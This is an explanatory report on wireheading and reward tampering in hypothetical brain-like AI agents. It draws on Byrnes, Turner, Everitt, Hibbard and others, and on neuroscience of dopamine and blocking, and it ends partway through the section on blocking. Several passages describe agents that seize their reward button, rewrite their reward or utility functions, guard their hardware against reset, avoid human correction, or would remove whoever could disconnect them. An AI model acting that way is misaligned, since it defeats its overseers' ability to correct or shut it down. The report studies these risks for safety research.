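# Whether a brain-like agent that understands its own reward circuitry would want the reward signal

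## The agent, its reward signal, and what wanting the signal means

A brain-like agent is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would learn and plan by the same general methods as the human brain. Like an animal, it would learn what to want from an internal reward signal, a quantity that rises when certain things happen and that changes what the agent has learned. Nobody has built such an agent. AI safety researchers disagree about what it would want once it understood its own workings, because an agent that knows where its reward signal comes from could in principle produce the signal directly, without whatever normally causes it. They call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their own brains. A wider term, reward tampering, covers any change an agent makes to its reward machinery, or to that machinery's inputs or outputs,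 to get more reward.

Much of the discussion starts from the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as two interacting systems, a learning subsystem that acquires its contents during the animal's life and a mostly innate steering subsystem that trains it. This is one researcher's synthesis, and many neuroscientists would dispute parts of it. But it describes a specific design, and its implications can be studied even if the brain does not match it exactly.

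### The parts of the agent

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes an agent with three main parts. The world-model is the agent's learned picture of how things work, which it uses to predict what a plan would lead to (a dropped ball will bounce). Part of it, the self-model, describes the agent itself and may come to include its reward circuitry. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a situation, thought or plan is. The reward function is a fixed rule that sets the timing and amount of reward. Programmers would write this rule for an AI, while in animals it is innate and, according to Byrnes, located largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The three parts are separate pieces of the program, so an engineer could locate the value function in the computer's memory without being able to interpret its contents.

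In this design, the agent can observe what its reward function does only as events happen. It cannot query the function about hypothetical cases, just as someone who expects a film to bore them the second time has to watch it to find out. The agent can therefore rely only on its learned parts when it makes decisions about the future.

To choose, the agent thinks of a plan, the world-model fills in the likely results, and the value function rates them. A plan with a high rating stays in mind and starts to control action, while a plan with a low one gives way to another. (Some other designs rate a plan by the reward it is predicted to bring, a difference that the next section takes up.)

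A real brain is more complicated than a model with one number for reward and one for value. In Byrnes's fuller version, the learned part makes dozens of separate forecasts about a plan, such as whether it will lead to eating salt. The hardwired part combines these forecasts with information from the body, such as how much salt the blood contains, so an animal short of salt can get some reward just from thinking of a salty cracker. The simpler model is enough for what follows.

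### One learning step

Suppose a rat hears a sound and then finds a piece of cheese. The reward function responds to the cheese with a reward of 1. The rat had never heard the sound before, so its value function had assigned it a value of 0. The prediction error is the actual reward minus the expected reward, here 1 − 0 = 1. This error raises the value of the sound, so next time the sound alone will seem promising to the rat.

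The standard formula also takes account of what lies further ahead. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* gives it in this form:

δₜ = [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ)

Here δₜ is the prediction error at time t, rₜ is the reward received, V(sₜ) is the value of the present situation and V(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the next. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ, where α is the learning rate, as *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* explains.

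With a learning rate of 0.5, and nothing of value after the cheese, the first trial raises the value of the sound from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the error at the cheese is only 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third the error is 0.25 and the value reaches 0.875. After ten trials the value is above 0.99 and the error is close to 0, although the cheese still delivers a reward of 1 every time. The sound itself then produces an error of about 0.9 if it comes without warning and γ is 0.9. If the experimenter withholds the cheese, the error is about −1 and the value of the sound falls by half.

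Many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical messenger released by certain cells in the midbrain, carries this error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount the finding that made the idea famous. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved much as the formula requires. The cells fired more for an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing for a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Later experiments tested whether this activity causes learning. When one cue already predicts a reward perfectly, rats normally learn nothing about a second cue added to it. Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on the rats' dopamine neurons in that situation, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

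Still, some evidence doesn't fit the hypothesis that dopamine signals reward prediction error. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, some respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value, and some experiments show dopamine supporting learning where there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the framework substantially or to abandon it. In August 2026, *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* reported that dopamine responses to rewards, omitted rewards and air puffs only partly reflected prediction error. The dispute matters less for a brain-like agent than it might seem, because its designers would write the error-driven update into the program, whatever chemistry drives learning in a rat. It matters more when someone predicts what the agent would do from how animals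 and people behave.

### Four things that share a name

In ordinary speech, "reward" can mean a piece of cheese, the brain's response to it, the enjoyment of eating it, or the appeal of getting more. Arguments about wireheading go wrong when the meaning of the word changes partway through.

The cheese is the event in the world that triggers reward. The reward signal is the quantity that the reward function sends out in response, which is 1 in the example. The signal differs from the prediction error, since after ten trials the signal is still 1 but the error is close to 0. It therefore also differs from dopamine, which carries the prediction error under the standard hypothesis. Schultz (2024) argues in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that each success raises the prediction, so only a better reward than before will bring the same burst of dopamine. In his account, this mechanism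 drives animals toward better rewards and may also cause restlessness and greed.

In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes treats pleasure as a different brain signal from the one that makes a plan attractive. The distinction is roughly between liking and wanting, though he thinks liking helps determine wanting. An appendix to the series tentatively proposes that pleasure is a hardwired signal in its own right. If that is correct, a person who seeks pleasure is not necessarily seeking the reward signal, and human hedonism is imperfect evidence about what a machine would do. A machine might also have a reward signal but no feelings.

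The learned value of a plan is a judgement made beforehand, and it can be too high or too low. A rat may run eagerly to a corner after someone has removed the cheese from it. It may also ignore a very rewarding food because it has never tasted that food. Value attaches to concepts in the world-model, so an agent cannot want something it has no concept of. It can therefore want its own reward signal only if it has a concept of the signal and learning has given that concept a high value. An agent that knows about the signal has the concept but does not necessarily value it highly.

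### What would count as wanting the signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A person who goes out for pizza would meet this definition by choosing the reward with no pizza over the pizza with no reward. The test does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly, so it can be used on a system whose internals nobody can read. Turner adds in a footnote that most people, unless really hungry, would probably choose the pleasure of the pizza over the pizza itself. That choice may not make them reward optimizers, because it is about pleasure, which Turner does not equate with prediction error.

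Another of Turner's examples shows where the test needs refining. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The button sends a current down a wire behind the wall, and the current sets the reward signal in the robot's memory. Reward has followed each of these events equally often, so the robot might have come to want any of them.

| What the robot wants | What it would do | The choice that gives it away |
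|---|---|---|
| The task: trash in the bin | Puts trash away, and leaves the button alone if pressing it would mean less trash put away | Turns down a free press that leaves the trash on the floor |
| The button: someone or something pressing it | Puts trash away while that is the best way to get a press; takes over the button, or the person who presses it, once it can | Takes the free press, but will not short the wire and leave the button untouched |
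| The wire: current flowing in it | Opens the wall and shorts the wire | Ignores the button, and sees no point in overwriting its own memory |
| The signal: a high number in memory | Overwrites the number, then guards the hardware against anyone who might reset it | Takes any route to a higher number, even with button and wire gone |

This whole row is an extrapolation from how the design works; no one has observed all of it in a single system. It does show that Turner's test cannot distinguish between the last three robots, since each would accept reward with the trash still on the floor. To find out whether a robot wants the button pressed or wants the signal, the tester can disconnect the button, make sure the robot knows, and then offer it a press. A robot that wants the signal loses interest at once, while one that wants the button pressed loses interest only after several presses have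 brought no reward and the negative prediction errors have lowered the value it assigns to a press. Shorting the wire and feeling the result changes a robot's value function, so only a choice made before that experience reveals what it originally wanted.

A robot that wants its reward button pressed can be dangerous, because it can abandon its task and take over its reward channel without wanting the reward signal itself. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes argues that a few presses would be enough to make a brain-like agent want more of them, if it can see the button being pressed and no other drive is strong enough to compete. Its owner could then promise a press in return for a billion dollars in profit, and the agent would work to earn it. But the agent would also try to seize the button as soon as that looked easier than earning the press, and it would have reason to get rid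 of anyone who might disconnect it. Byrnes's *Self-dialogue* compares the agent to someone who gets cookies from a machine for thinking about wispy clouds. Given a safe way to hack the machine, that person would take the cookies and never think about the clouds again.

Turner's test gives a yes or a no, but a desire for the signal can also come in degrees. In 2021 Byrnes distinguished a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which reward is "the sum total of everything that I care about". In 2022 he defined the strong drive as wanting more reward and being ready to do anything to get it. An agent that has other desires but always lets reward override them has the strong drive only by the 2022 definition. That definition is more useful to a designer, because an agent that also cares about clean floors might still ruin them to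 get more reward. This report uses the 2022 definition from here on.

The word "weak" can also mislead. A weak desire is one that other desires can outweigh, but they may rarely do so. A robot that cares a great deal about trash and slightly about its reward signal will still tamper with the signal to raise it if doing so is easy, nobody is watching, and it has a spare moment when the trash won't suffer.

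### The two positions and what depends on them

On the first position, a capable agent trained by reward ends up wanting reward. Researchers have long spoken in similar terms. The standard textbook, as Turner quotes it, defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Training favours whatever behaviour collects the most reward, and an agent that aims at the signal itself will do at least as well as one that aims at trash or cheese, and better when pursuing those objects doesn't earn the most reward. If an agent has earned reward both for solving mazes and for writing sonnets, reward is one of the few things the two tasks have in common. Turner concedes that such broad training may reinforce thinking about reward. On this view, an agent that understands its own reward circuitry can finally recognise that it wanted reward all along.

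Turner and Byrnes defend the second position, that reward shapes an agent's desires without becoming their object. When the trash robot gets its reward, the update strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and those were thoughts about trash. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it, so the selection argument doesn't show that the agent will want the signal in particular. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. A robot that already wants the trash put away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, which gives it a reason not to press it. Turner holds that wireheading was never likely without some specific explanation of how thoughts about reward came to dominate, but a note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free methods, in which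 the program has no separate world-model to plan with. Byrnes writes about agents that do have one, and says only that a robot with a reward button might or might not want to grab it.

A designer needs to know which position is right because people write the reward function. Byrnes's essay *Two subsystems* (2022) lists what might go into the hardwired part of such an agent: drives that intelligence may need, such as curiosity; other human drives, such as kindness to friends; and anything else a programmer can think of, even an innate urge to predict stock prices correctly. If every capable agent comes to want the signal, this choice hardly affects what the agent finally wants, and the effort should go into keeping the agent away from its own circuitry. That would be hard, because an agent bent on wireheading would foresee that people might shut it down and repair the fault, and would plan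 against them. If desires instead form around whatever preceded the reward, then the content of the reward function and what the agent was attending to when reward arrived both matter a great deal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks for research on this choice and lists wireheading among the remaining obstacles.

Neither position settles the question for every design, so it makes sense to examine a given agent in four steps. The first is to check whether its planner rates plans by the reward they are predicted to bring or by what the agent wants at present. If it rates them by predicted reward, the answer follows almost directly from the design, and the remaining steps matter much less. If it rates them by present wants, the answer depends on how those wants arose, so the second step is to check which concepts gain value when reward arrives, and whether the signal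 is ever one of them. The third is to check whether the agent would ever produce the signal directly, by accident or out of curiosity, since a single trial could change what it wants. The fourth is to consider how greater intelligence and a more accurate self-model would change the first three answers.

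## Checking whether the planner scores predicted reward or present desires

A reward-predicting planner scores a plan by how much reward signal it predicts the plan will bring. A current-value planner scores the plan's predicted results by the values it holds when choosing. The two usually pick the same plan, because reward tends to come with the things the agent has learned to value, but their choices differ when a plan would alter the reward circuitry.

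Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for each kind of score, simplified to an agent that acts only once:

Predicted reward: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

Present value: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Here V(a) is the score of action a, s is a state of the world that a might lead to, and r is the reward the agent would observe in that state. Each P is a probability according to the agent's own beliefs. The utility function u assigns a number to every state. The sums run over all possible states, and the first also runs over all possible rewards. Suppose that in one of these states the reward sensor is stuck at its maximum. The first formula gives that state the highest possible value. The second doesn't include r, so the stuck sensor adds nothing to the score unless u assigns higher numbers to states with stuck sensors.

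### Planners that score predicted reward

The formal argument that such a planner will wirehead dates to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which Ring and Orseau gave an idealised agent a "delusion box". They modelled the agent on AIXI, a mathematical description of a maximally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent puts into it. At first it lets everything through unchanged. The agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes, so the agent can program the box to replace that number with 1 and leave its other observations unchanged.

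The agent does not know whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, since that brings a reward of 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent gets full reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, it will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and if r̄ is 0.9, by the time it is about 91% sure. Hibbard (2012) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* that exploring can bring P as close to 1 as needed. Only an agent that already gets full reward therefore has nothing to gain from the box. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument, not a complete proof.

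*AIXIJS*, a master's thesis (Aslanides, 2016), later demonstrated this with approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser. The agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until this second tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action is equally rewarding.

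The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stepped on it, so it was acting on a prediction, which is what distinguishes a reward-predicting planner. The demonstration is weaker evidence about whether an agent would find such a route by itself. This agent could head for the tile only if its model already included what the tile does, and Aslanides built the grid to illustrate a conclusion researchers had already reached.

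Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a related result about agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. They call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. They show in Theorem 14 that no plan scores higher for such an agent than switching to a utility function that returns 1 for everything. If γ again discounts later moments, this plan is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

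Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. After that it has no reason to win, only a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old utility function. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for an agent that subverts the reward or evidence coming in from outside, so they don't use it for this case. But a planner that scores the future by the reward it will then receive has a motive for both kinds of reward tampering.

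These results follow from the design only if the agent has a way to tamper, knows what tampering would do, and expects more reward from it than from honest work over the whole period it plans for. Theorem 14 assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody changes it back. If the designers would undo the change within a minute, tampering might not be worthwhile unless the agent could stop them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and argue for a simplified case that the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still see any threat coming because it falsifies only its reward.

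### Planners that score by present values

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, explains the alternative by imagining a box that calculates how good a situation is. If the designers put the box outside the planner and reward the planner according to the box's output, a capable planner will learn to modify the box. If they build the box into the planner and use it to score imagined futures, the planner uses the current box to score even those futures in which the box has been modified, so the modification itself does not raise the score. Demski calls the second design an observation-utility agent.

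The term "observation-utility agent" comes from a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who argued that agents built to maximise reward would pursue it whether or not they achieved what their designers wanted. An observation-utility agent instead applies its own utility function to the history of what it has observed and done. This assumes that somebody can write the function down. For cases where nobody can, Dewey proposed an agent that keeps a pool of possible utility functions and gives more weight to those the evidence supports.

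A fixed goal is not enough if the agent checks it only against what its senses report. Ring and Orseau considered an agent whose goal was to see a certain sequence of observations, and argued that it would use the delusion box too, since the box can produce the sequence faster than the world can. Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he would avoid anything that gave him a false picture of how they were.

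Hibbard analyzes two small artificial worlds. The first has three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them, and it gains utility when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. The variables follow a pattern that breaks 1% of the time, so an agent that stopped watching would soon lose track of them, and Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite its observations. In the second world, an agent that keeps watching matches the variable 87.5% of the time, while one that overwrites its observations matches it 50% of the time.

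Hibbard says that two examples do not prove the general case. His approach also requires the designers to describe what they want in terms that will match something in the agent's model. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent must develop concepts of John Smith and of his health. The world must also be somewhat unpredictable. In a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need further observations, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself.

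Theorem 16, from the same 2016 paper as Theorem 14, covers changes to the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it scores every future moment by its present utility function and foresees how changing itself would change its later actions. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, its later actions will be as good by its original utility function as if it had never modified itself. A realistic chess program whose utility function values winning keeps that function, because a version that valued every position equally would lose games. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its utility nor its predictions about the world depend on the modifications themselves. Hibbard proved a similar result in 2012, but only for an agent that modifies itself only when this is a strict improvement. Theorem 16 also covers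 an agent that breaks ties at random.

A current-value planner protects its values only if it models itself well enough to foresee what it would lose. The paper also describes an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present utility function but assumes that its future self will go on acting as before, however it changes its own code. This agent is indifferent to self-modification and might ruin itself by accident. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, offers himself as an example of an agent with this foresight. He can predict that becoming addicted to methamphetamine would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

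Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same principle to an agent with a reward function that can change, and call it current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). They trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. A standard agent adds up the rewards it will get from whatever reward function is in force at each future time t. A current-RF agent choosing at time k scores all the future states with the function it has at time k:

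Standard: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Current-RF: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state at time t, Θ is the setting of the reward function, and R is the reward it gives for that state.

They illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past a human user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on two special tiles. The optimal standard agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. A current-RF agent that foresees how new settings would change its later behaviour avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. A current-RF agent that ignores this effect has no motive to touch the tiles or avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and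 it collects diamonds.

An agent with foresight therefore protects its values from its designers as well as from itself. In 2016, Everitt and his co-authors treated the ignorant agent's indifference to changes in its values as a danger. By 2021 they saw that it could also be useful, because it lets people correct a mistake. The choice between the two agents depends on whether accidental damage or a badly written reward function is the greater worry.

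The 2021 results depend on three assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, it must carry no information about what will happen next, and the reward for a state must depend only on that state, not on later changes to the reward function. The first assumption fails if people can read the agent's reward function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The second assumption is unnecessary if the agent ignores the effect of new settings.

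### An agent can keep its values and still fool them

In a footnote to the chess example, Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out the program altering the chessboard software so that it reports high rewards for lost games. They define the program's original utility as the last reward it received, so the program could keep that utility function unchanged and still pursue the reward number by any available route. Judging plans by present values therefore gives no protection against tampering if the agent presently values the reading on its reward sensor.

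The 2021 paper has a second grid for this problem, in which the reward function's only input is the agent's camera image and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Current-RF optimization does not help, since the present reward function assigns full reward to the doctored image. One remedy is to base reward on the whole history of observations and actions, which would include the tampering. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable rule of this kind exists whenever some fixed strategy reliably does the task. But a rule that rewards only that strategy is not much use, because the designers could have programmed the strategy.

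Their other remedy, from Hibbard, is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about where the diamonds are. This works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could get reward by entering belief states that the function misreads.

This kind of tampering is more attractive when the agent and its reward function have separate cameras. If they share one, covering the lens with fake diamonds also makes it harder for the agent to find its way around, whereas covering a separate camera doesn't affect what the agent itself can see.

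### How much it takes to value the signal

A current-value planner may value several things, possibly including the reward signal, and this affects whether it would rewire its reward circuit. In an invented example, an agent wants trash in the bin. An honest plan puts ten pieces there and yields 10 units of reward signal, while rewiring the circuit puts no trash in the bin and yields 1000 units of signal. A reward-predicting planner compares 10 units of signal with 1000 and rewires, whereas a current-value planner that values only binned trash compares ten pieces with none and leaves the circuit alone.

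Suppose the current-value planner gives each piece of trash a value of 1 and each unit of signal a value of w. The honest plan scores 10 + 10w and rewiring scores 1000w, so the agent rewires if 990w exceeds 10, or w exceeds about 0.01. It can care almost a hundred times more about a piece of trash than about a unit of signal and still give up all the trash for the signal. The figure of 1000 was arbitrary, and if rewiring brought 10¹⁶ units, as in Aslanides's grid, the threshold would fall to about 10⁻¹⁵. A small w therefore doesn't prevent rewiring if the agent can make the signal as large as it likes.

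A cap on the signal's value can reverse the choice. Suppose the signal can add at most 5 to a plan's score, however much signal there is.

| How the planner scores a plan | Honest plan | Rewiring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 10 | 1000 | Rewires |
| Present value, w = 0 | 10 | 0 | Stays honest |
| Present value, w = 0.005 | 10.05 | 5 | Stays honest |
| Present value, w = 0.1 | 11 | 100 | Rewires |
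| Present value, w = 0.1, signal capped at 5 | 11 | 5 | Stays honest |

Any cap of 10 or less keeps the agent honest whatever w is, because the honest plan already gets 10 from the trash. A higher cap leaves a range of w in which the agent rewires. With a cap of 50, that range is about 0.01 to 4. Above 4 the agent is honest again, because the ordinary signal from putting trash away is already so near the cap that rewiring would add less than the trash is worth.

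A cap helps only if the agent also values something else. Ring and Orseau's agent can never get more than 1 unit of reward per step, but it still uses the delusion box because only reward adds to its score. A cap also fails when the agent can have both. If it can put away the trash and then rewire, it gets 10 units of the other thing it values and 1000 of the signal. With w at 0.1 and the signal's contribution capped at 5, that plan scores 15, while putting away the trash without rewiring scores 11.

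In a brain-like agent, w and the cap would come from learning rather than from a programmer. The value the agent learns to put on its signal need not grow in proportion to the amount of signal it imagines.

### Where Byrnes places the brain

Byrnes thinks the brain is much closer to a current-value planner than to a reward-predicting one. A brain-like agent cannot run imagined plans through its reward function, as current-RF optimization requires, so it has to use its learned value function. Its world-model may correctly predict that a plan would bring an enormous reward while its value function rates the same plan as ordinary. The agent chooses by the value function's rating, and knowing about the mismatch does not correct it.

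Byrnes therefore compares a brain-like agent to Demski's observation-utility agent, except that reward keeps revising the brain-like agent's values. The agent judges a plan by its current desires, but the reward that follows from carrying out the plan may change those desires. So the argument behind Theorem 16 can explain why such an agent turns down rewiring now, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep doing so. The fourth check covers what would happen if the agent's values came to match its reward function completely.

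The theorems also assume a utility function that gives one number to each state or history, while a brain-like agent puts value on thoughts. Byrnes points out that "going to the gym" can feel less appealing than "going to the gym to get ripped", although the trip is the same. The agent could likewise rate rewiring differently if it thought of it as a great deal of reward than if it thought of it as never putting trash away again. The theorems do not cover such preferences, and the agent's choice could depend on which description came to mind first.

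The learning rule trains the value function to predict reward, and in familiar situations a well-trained value function does come close to the reward that follows. But prediction errors correct it only for situations the agent has been in. If the agent has never rewired itself, no error has raised the value of rewiring, and its rating of rewiring depends on how it already values the concepts involved. So it is only partly right to object that a brain-like agent is just a reward-predicting planner with a poor predictor, which more training would make good. The objection is strongest against an agent whose value function generalises so well that a description of the reward circuit is enough to raise its rating of rewiring.

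Everitt and Hutter show how learning from reward can go wrong even in an agent designed to care about the world. Their agent, much like Dewey's, treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. If it scores each possible future with the utility function it would believe in after seeing that future's reward, the score equals the expected reward. It would then choose the stuck sensor, because it would take the sensor's reading as evidence that things were going very well. They prevent this by allowing only actions for which the rewards the agent expects to see match those implied by its beliefs about the utility function. A brain-like agent avoids this particular problem as long as it scores the plan before the new reward can revise its values.

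### What to look for in a real design

If the program is readable, an engineer can start with the function that scores imagined plans. If the world-model predicts reward and the planner adds up the predicted rewards, the agent is a reward-predicting planner. According to Everitt and Hutter, most model-based reinforcement learning is based on beliefs about which states and rewards an action would lead to. So an engineer should not assume that an agent is a current-value planner just because it has a learned value function. Many planners could use both predicted rewards and learned values, for instance by adding up predicted rewards for six steps and using learned values for everything after that. Such an agent would be open to any tampering that its model predicts will affect reward within those six steps.

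If a reward predictor has learned only that trash in the bin brings reward, and it ignores the agent's circuitry, it will give rewiring a low score and the agent will behave like a current-value planner. That could change once the agent's knowledge of its own circuits can influence the predictor. The engineer therefore needs to know whether a fact about the reward machinery, learned from a manual for example, can raise the score of a plan the agent has never tried.

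For a current-value planner, the engineer should also check what the scoring function takes as input. A function that reads raw sensor data or the reward number is vulnerable to false inputs, while one that reads the agent's beliefs about the world is safer if the function interprets those beliefs correctly. The engineer should also check whether the planner accounts for changes to its own future values, since that determines whether it will resist correction.

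When nobody can read the agent's program, a tester can adapt the disconnected-button test by convincing the agent that putting trash away will no longer bring any reward. A pure reward-predicting planner stops at once, unless the trash helps it get reward in some other way, while a current-value planner that wants the trash put away carries on at first. Telling the agent about a lever that maximises its reward signal is less informative, because a reward-predicting planner would pull it, but so might a current-value planner that already valued the signal.

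## Checking which concepts get the credit when reward arrives

A current-value planner pursues its own reward signal only if it already values the signal. In a brain-like agent, values come from credit assignment, the process that determines which concepts gain value when reward arrives. The second check is therefore whether the agent's concept of its reward signal gains any value through this process.

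*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes credit assignment as a demon that edits the agent's desires. The demon can see the reward signal and how much the agent wanted what just happened, and it tries to make the two match. It doesn't understand the world or the desires it edits, so it relies on rules of thumb. For example, when a reward is larger than expected, it might raise the value of whatever the agent is thinking about then. An agent busy with a task is mostly thinking about things in the world, so its learned values attach mostly to features of the world.

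A rule this simple makes mistakes. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and thinking she had found true love, then discovering that evening that she was coming down with flu. A brain-like agent could credit the reward signal by a similar accident, so it helps to know what makes that more or less likely.

### Turner's pizza

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Some of these were about the fun of seeing friends or the shop being nearby. Others were closer to motor commands, such as raising the slice when hungry. None of them was about reward, so credit assignment doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward.

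Turner then supposes that the person went for pizza because they expected it to be very rewarding, or to activate their reward circuitry. These thoughts did help to bring about the reward, so credit assignment strengthens them too. If this keeps happening, the person will more and more often choose things because they are rewarding, which Turner describes as a path to wireheading. But even this person had to notice the shop and walk in, so some of the credit still goes to thoughts about the world.

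Much therefore depends on how often the agent thinks about reward before receiving it. In 2022 Turner saw no particular reason to expect such thoughts early in training. A robot that puts trash away in a blue room could just as easily think about making the wall blue, and nobody expects it to end up wanting blue walls. This comparison is weaker for an agent that has read about reinforcement learning before anyone starts rewarding it, a point Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, so it may already have thoughts about reward that later training could strengthen.

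The note that limits Turner's essay to model-free methods matters here as well. In those methods, credit makes a certain kind of choice more likely in similar situations. In a brain-like agent, credit gives value to a concept, and the planner then favours any plan that it expects to bring that concept about, including plans it has never tried. If the pizza eater worked by model-free learning, some misplaced credit might only make them eat more pizza. With a brain-like planner, they might also start reading about drugs and electrodes. (The line between the two kinds is not sharp, since model-free training can produce a program that has learned to plan internally.)

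### Timing, finders keepers and biases

For agents that do plan with a world-model, Byrnes's 2021 essay names timing as one of three things that affect whether the reward signal gets credit. If credit goes mainly to what comes just before an unexpected reward, the signal is unlikely to get much, because the agent notices it only after the reward has come. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, Byrnes's imaginary optimist and pessimist debate the matter and agree that a person feels a reward only after it has happened. The optimist adds that an AI can't observe its reward signal in advance either, whereas it can see a cookie before eating it.

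This protection is imperfect. Byrnes gives the example of someone thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. To avoid linking the pain to the television, the brain has to turn its attention to the pain and its likely causes before it assigns credit. Byrnes thinks it mostly succeeds. But if attention can also turn to a sudden reward before credit assignment finishes, a thought about the reward may be active in time to gain value.

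The window for credit can also be long. Animals that become nauseous come to dislike whatever they tasted a few hours earlier, and Byrnes points to evidence that taste neurons stay in a flagged state for hours after firing. An AI's designers would choose the length of this window. If they made it long, a thought about one reward could still be eligible for credit when the next reward arrived.

Byrnes calls the next factor "finders keepers". Once an agent predicts a reward accurately, there is no prediction error to change its values, so the concept that first predicted the reward keeps its value. For example, a child learns that eating candy brings reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the candy. This knowledge does not make them want the signals, because the candy already predicts the reward and there is no error left to give the signals value.

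The last factor is a built-in bias about which concepts can gain credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but not the other way round. Byrnes suspects that credit also favours concepts closely tied to the senses over abstract ones, though he says he is still confused about how this works. Such a bias would make a concept of reward learned from a neuroscience textbook less likely to gain credit. In a machine, the bias might favour the reward signal instead if the programmers feed the reward number into the world-model like any other sensor reading, because the signal would then be one of the simplest inputs the agent has.

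### Blocking in rats

Finders keepers has a counterpart in animal learning, which psychologists call blocking. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes the original experiments, in which Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. From time to time he turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes and then gave the rats a half-second electric shock. Rats that expect a shock press the bar less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during those three minutes by the total for those three minutes and the three before them. A score of 0.50 means the rat ignored the cue, and a score of 0 means it stopped pressing altogether. The table gives the median scores when the light came on alone.

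| Training before the test | Score for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 shocks | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 shocks, then noise and light together, 8 shocks | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 shocks | 0.44 |
| Noise alone, 16 shocks, then noise and light together, 8 shocks four times as strong | 0.14 |

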